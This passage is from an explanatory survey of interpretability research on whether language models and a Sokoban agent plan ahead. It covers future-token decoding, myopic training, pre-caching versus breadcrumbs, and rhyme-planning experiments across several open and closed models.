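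All five share an architecture that suits this method unusually well, because its memory is laid out like the board and its kernels move information one square at a time. Other networks may solve the game differently. Even for this one, Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, as it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square can also change which plan the network selects, for reasons unrelated to which plan is better.

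## Future words in language models: by-product or preparation

Researchers could find the DRC agent's routes in its memory, which is laid out like the board. A language model has no such map of the sentence it is writing. It produces one token at a time, but its attention heads can read the activations it computed for earlier tokens. These activations often contain information about words the model has not yet written, and researchers disagree about why.

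### Decoding a token from further back

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover later tokens from the activations on a single token in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For example, GPT-J continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York", and the researchers asked whether they could recover "York" from the activations on "in".

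The best method in "Future Lens" copied activations from a middle layer of GPT-J into a separate run of the model on an unrelated ten-token prompt, which had been trained to bring out upcoming tokens. It found the token after next more than 48% of the time. Linear models that predicted that token directly from the same layer's activations were right about 25% of the time, and a baseline that used only how often one token follows another was right 20.1% of the time.

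Pal and colleagues' linear models beat a table of word pairs by only about five points. Their best method could also use GPT-J's remaining layers and was given the correct token in between, so completing "New" with "York" was easy. They tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average. When a model always writes its most probable token, the prompt determines the whole continuation, so some success was likely whether or not GPT-J prepares for later words.

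### Training a network not to prepare

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for such results. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, features the model computes for the next token anyway also help with later ones. For example, GPT-J has to work out that the arena is in New York to write "New", and this also helps it write "York". Under the pre-caching explanation, the model computes some features because they will help predict later tokens, even if they are useless for the next one.

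Untrained-network baselines and control tasks cannot separate these explanations, because they test how much of the score is due to the probe. Wu and colleagues changed the network's training instead. Suppose that the model has a separate copy of its weights, θ_i, for each position i in the text. The total loss ℓ is the sum of the prediction errors ℓ_j at all positions j. Since information flows only forwards, the weights at position i affect the error there and at later positions. The gradient, which tells training how to change the weights, is therefore

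∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve the prediction of the next token. The terms with j > i change the computation at position i to reduce errors at later positions, and they are the training signal for pre-caching. A real transformer uses the same weights at every position, but its gradient is still a sum of these terms.

Myopic training removes the terms with j > i. The model can still read the activations at earlier positions, but its later errors no longer affect how it learns to compute them. The measure of pre-caching is the myopia gap:

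myopia gap = loss of the best myopic model − loss of the best ordinary model

If the gap is small, breadcrumbs are nearly enough for good predictions.

To check that the method detects pre-caching, Wu and colleagues built a task that requires it. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

y_n = z_n · Σ_{i=1..10} sin(10·x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) · x_n

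When the switch is 0, the model repeats x_n. When it is 1, the model needs sin(10·x) for each of the previous ten inputs. A two-layer transformer can compute sin(10·x_n) as soon as x_n arrives and store it for later positions, although the answer at position n never uses it. Without the stored values, it has to compute ten sines in a single layer.

The table compares the two kinds of training. The losses are divided by p, and a model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

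| p | Chance that a stored sine is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models solve the task, while the myopic ones do barely better than always answering zero. Ordinary training produces pre-caching even when nine out of ten stored values go unused. Linear probes also found sin(10·x_n) in the first layer of the ordinary models. A linear probe could not have computed this value from the raw input, because the correlation between x_n and sin(10·x_n) is below 10⁻²⁰.

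On ordinary text the gap was small. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 64-token passages. The ordinary model's loss was 3.28 and the myopic model's was 3.40. This gap of 0.12 means the ordinary model typically gave the right token about 13% more probability. A model that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from reading the earlier text.

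They also trained a model that read the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions but whose own computation was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. GPT-2 therefore gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

Wu and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. For this test, they continued training existing models instead of starting from scratch. Some pre-cached features from the models' ordinary training may therefore have survived the myopic phase, so the true gap could be larger. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the test could not detect preparation over longer distances.

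Even a large gap would not show that a model plans its words. In the sine task, the model computes an intermediate value for later answers without representing any of those answers. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) gives an example in which the prepared feature describes the past. The model reads random tokens and must then name the one that most often followed "A". To do this, it has to record at every token whether the previous one was "A", which doesn't help it predict the next random token. Models with ordinary training got 99% right, and myopic ones got 76%.

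Rofin and colleagues also found a gap on text, about six times as large as the one Wu's group found with GPT-2. Their model was far smaller, so the gap does not depend on model size alone. They trained four-layer transformers on simple children's stories, and the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Training lasted only 1,000 steps, so some of the gap may exist only because myopic models learn more slowly. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, which suggests that simple grammar needs no pre-caching.

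Weight sharing is a source of apparent foresight that neither the by-product nor the preparation explanation covers. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns for one position also runs at others, where it may be useless. A feature can therefore persist under myopic training without helping the current prediction.

### Which features help to predict later tokens

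Retraining a large model to remove pre-caching is expensive, so Rofin and colleagues developed a score that needs only the finished model and applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They started from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any one time. For each feature w, they found texts in which it was strongly active, set it to zero at its most active token i, and measured how far the model's predictions shifted over the next ten or so tokens. If d_j is the shift in the prediction of token j, the score is

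Q(w) = (Σ_{j>i+1} d_j) / d_{i+1}

A feature that shifts the next prediction by 0.10 and all later ones by 0.05 in total has a Q of 0.5. A high Q means the feature mainly affects later tokens, which is characteristic of pre-caching. Across 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, and a feature for class and method definitions in code had the highest Q. Features related to code, mathematics and text structure were unusually common at both extremes.

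Rofin and colleagues then tested whether the high-Q features make future tokens decodable. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the activations on one token, and measured how close each feature's direction lies to the directions each map uses most. If decodability came from pre-caching, high-Q features should lie closer. The correlation between Q and closeness was negative at every look-ahead distance, so the maps relied more on features that also serve the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis" and conclude that look-ahead in language models does not arise from implicit planning.

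The result is good evidence about what makes ordinary text predictable a few tokens ahead, but weaker evidence against planning. A map trained on ordinary text will favour features that often help, such as the topic, over a plan that matters once in a thousand sentences. Because the map is linear, it would also miss a feature that helps only in combination with later text, as one marking an open bracket in code might. A plan can even have a low Q, because if a model chooses its present word to suit a later one, the feature for the later word strongly affects the next prediction and the score classes it as direct.

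### When a later word shapes this one

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in a language model. The model must represent a later word in a way that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may immediately represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" next whichever state the prompt named, so the representation of "Austin" did not shape that word and the second condition is not met.

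Researchers can test for forward planning by changing the model's representation of a later word and checking whether that word changes in the output. To test for backward planning, they also have to check whether the words in between change. Decoding the later word from the model's representations doesn't test for either kind of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. They used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that were active on the word "is" and represented the coming noun.

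Where a model had succeeded, setting these features to zero made the right article less likely. Where it had failed, multiplying them by five made the right article much more likely. Both effects were almost entirely confined to "an", which is unsurprising because a model writes "a" by default. In a control with randomly chosen features, setting them to zero occasionally did harm, but multiplying them by five never helped.

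Hanna and Ameisen tested whether an "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, merely because the two words often occur together. They froze all other features, so that the planning features could act only on the output, and the effects became much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would involve no planning. Hanna and Ameisen consider this explanation much less plausible for the choice between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", where they find the same mechanism.

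This kind of planning doesn't require pre-caching. Representing "accountant" reduces the error on the very next token, "an", so a model could learn to do this under myopic training too. The feature would then still be available when the model writes "accountant", which makes it both a breadcrumb in the sense of Wu and colleagues and part of a plan in the sense of Hanna and Ameisen. Evidence for breadcrumbs is therefore not evidence against planning, though the Gemma 2 study treats it that way. Conversely, the stored sines are an example of pre-caching without a plan.

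### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyme allows tests over longer distances, because a poet who wants a good ending has to write the whole line to fit it. In 2025, Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

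When the researchers suppressed those features, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too. The original line made a comparison with "like a", while the new one read "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases, usually after a phrase that led up to it. Because the edit at the line break changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, the result meets both conditions for planning.

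Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment because the model is closed, so several groups have looked for the same behaviour in open models, with mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. The model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%.

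The study found little backward planning. It removed the last word from lines written with and without the edit, then had the model, still under the edit, finish each one. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the words written under the edit did not make that rhyme more likely. The internal features suggest a simpler procedure, in which the model looks back to the first line near the end of the second, picks up the sound it has to match, and finds a word that fits. However, the edit may have pushed so strongly towards the new rhyme that it hid any help from the preceding words.

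Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested the words in between more directly in *What's the plan?*. They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new final word. The remaining words of the second line were then the only clue to the rhyme. In all 23 open models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance.

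This result alone could come from the subject of the poem. First lines that end in "-ight" may often be about the night, and a second line on that subject would suggest "light" without any plan. Maar and colleagues also ran an intervention that partly addresses this. For each pair of rhyme families, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines from each family, took the difference, and added 1.5 times that difference to the activations on one token of a new first line. The model usually switched its rhyme to the other family. When they removed the first line and the last word of the second line, the model completed these altered second lines with the new rhyme about as often as it had completed unaltered ones with the original rhyme.

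In one of their examples, the original line is "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered the model towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The edit therefore changed the intermediate words as well as the rhyme. But the averages may also have picked up differences in subject between the two sets of lines, in which case the edit would add some of the meaning of "night" as well as its sound.

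The position of the edit is another difficulty. In most of the 23 models, the edit worked only on the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is much like changing the word itself, so any model that can rhyme will then produce a different rhyme, whether or not it chose one in advance. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. If changing its activations changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before it started the second line.

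*Where's the Plan?* (May 2026) compared the line break in a rhyming couplet with the first word of the second line, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its probes could predict the rhyming word from the line break, on average eight tokens ahead, though they had failed at that distance on ordinary text. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. The study then replaced the activations at each position with those from a couplet with another rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme.

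| Model | Can a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Replacing the last word's activations | Replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Changes the rhyme until about layer 30 | Changes up to 63% of rhymes, at layer 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Changes the rhyme at every layer | Almost no effect |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Changes the rhyme at every layer | Almost no effect |

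In two of the three models, the rhyme can be decoded at the line break, but the model does not appear to use the information there. Attention heads may copy the sound to the line break as they copy much other information, while the model gets it directly from the end of the first line when producing later words. Decoding alone would have suggested the same kind of plan in all three models.

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads carry most of it. When the study changed only what these heads copy from the last word, 57% of rhymes switched, compared with 63% when it replaced all of the line break's activations. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, and the 95% interval for the 63% is 48% to 78%. The difference between the models is still far too large to be noise.

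Replacing the activations in this way tests only the final rhyme, so it shows only forward planning. The line break might hold just the sound that the last word must match, which is a fact about the first line, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku's features represented a particular future word. Maar and colleagues found evidence for backward planning in Gemma-3-27B, where edits at the line break also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Edits at that position had a pronounced effect in only two of the models they studied, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma 2 9B.

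Size alone does not explain which models prepare at the line break, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama does not prepare there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training matters too. During pretraining, a model predicts text that people have already written, so if it wrongly predicts "a", the text still supplies "an" and the model continues from the correct word. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, as the Sokoban agent does after a bad push, and may be under more pressure to plan.

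None of these studies tested that idea directly. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on planning than their base versions, but the tuned models also rhymed better, so the comparison does not show which improvement came first. All the models studied are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Preparation generally increased with size within a model family, so the small effects in the open models may not carry over to those stronger models.
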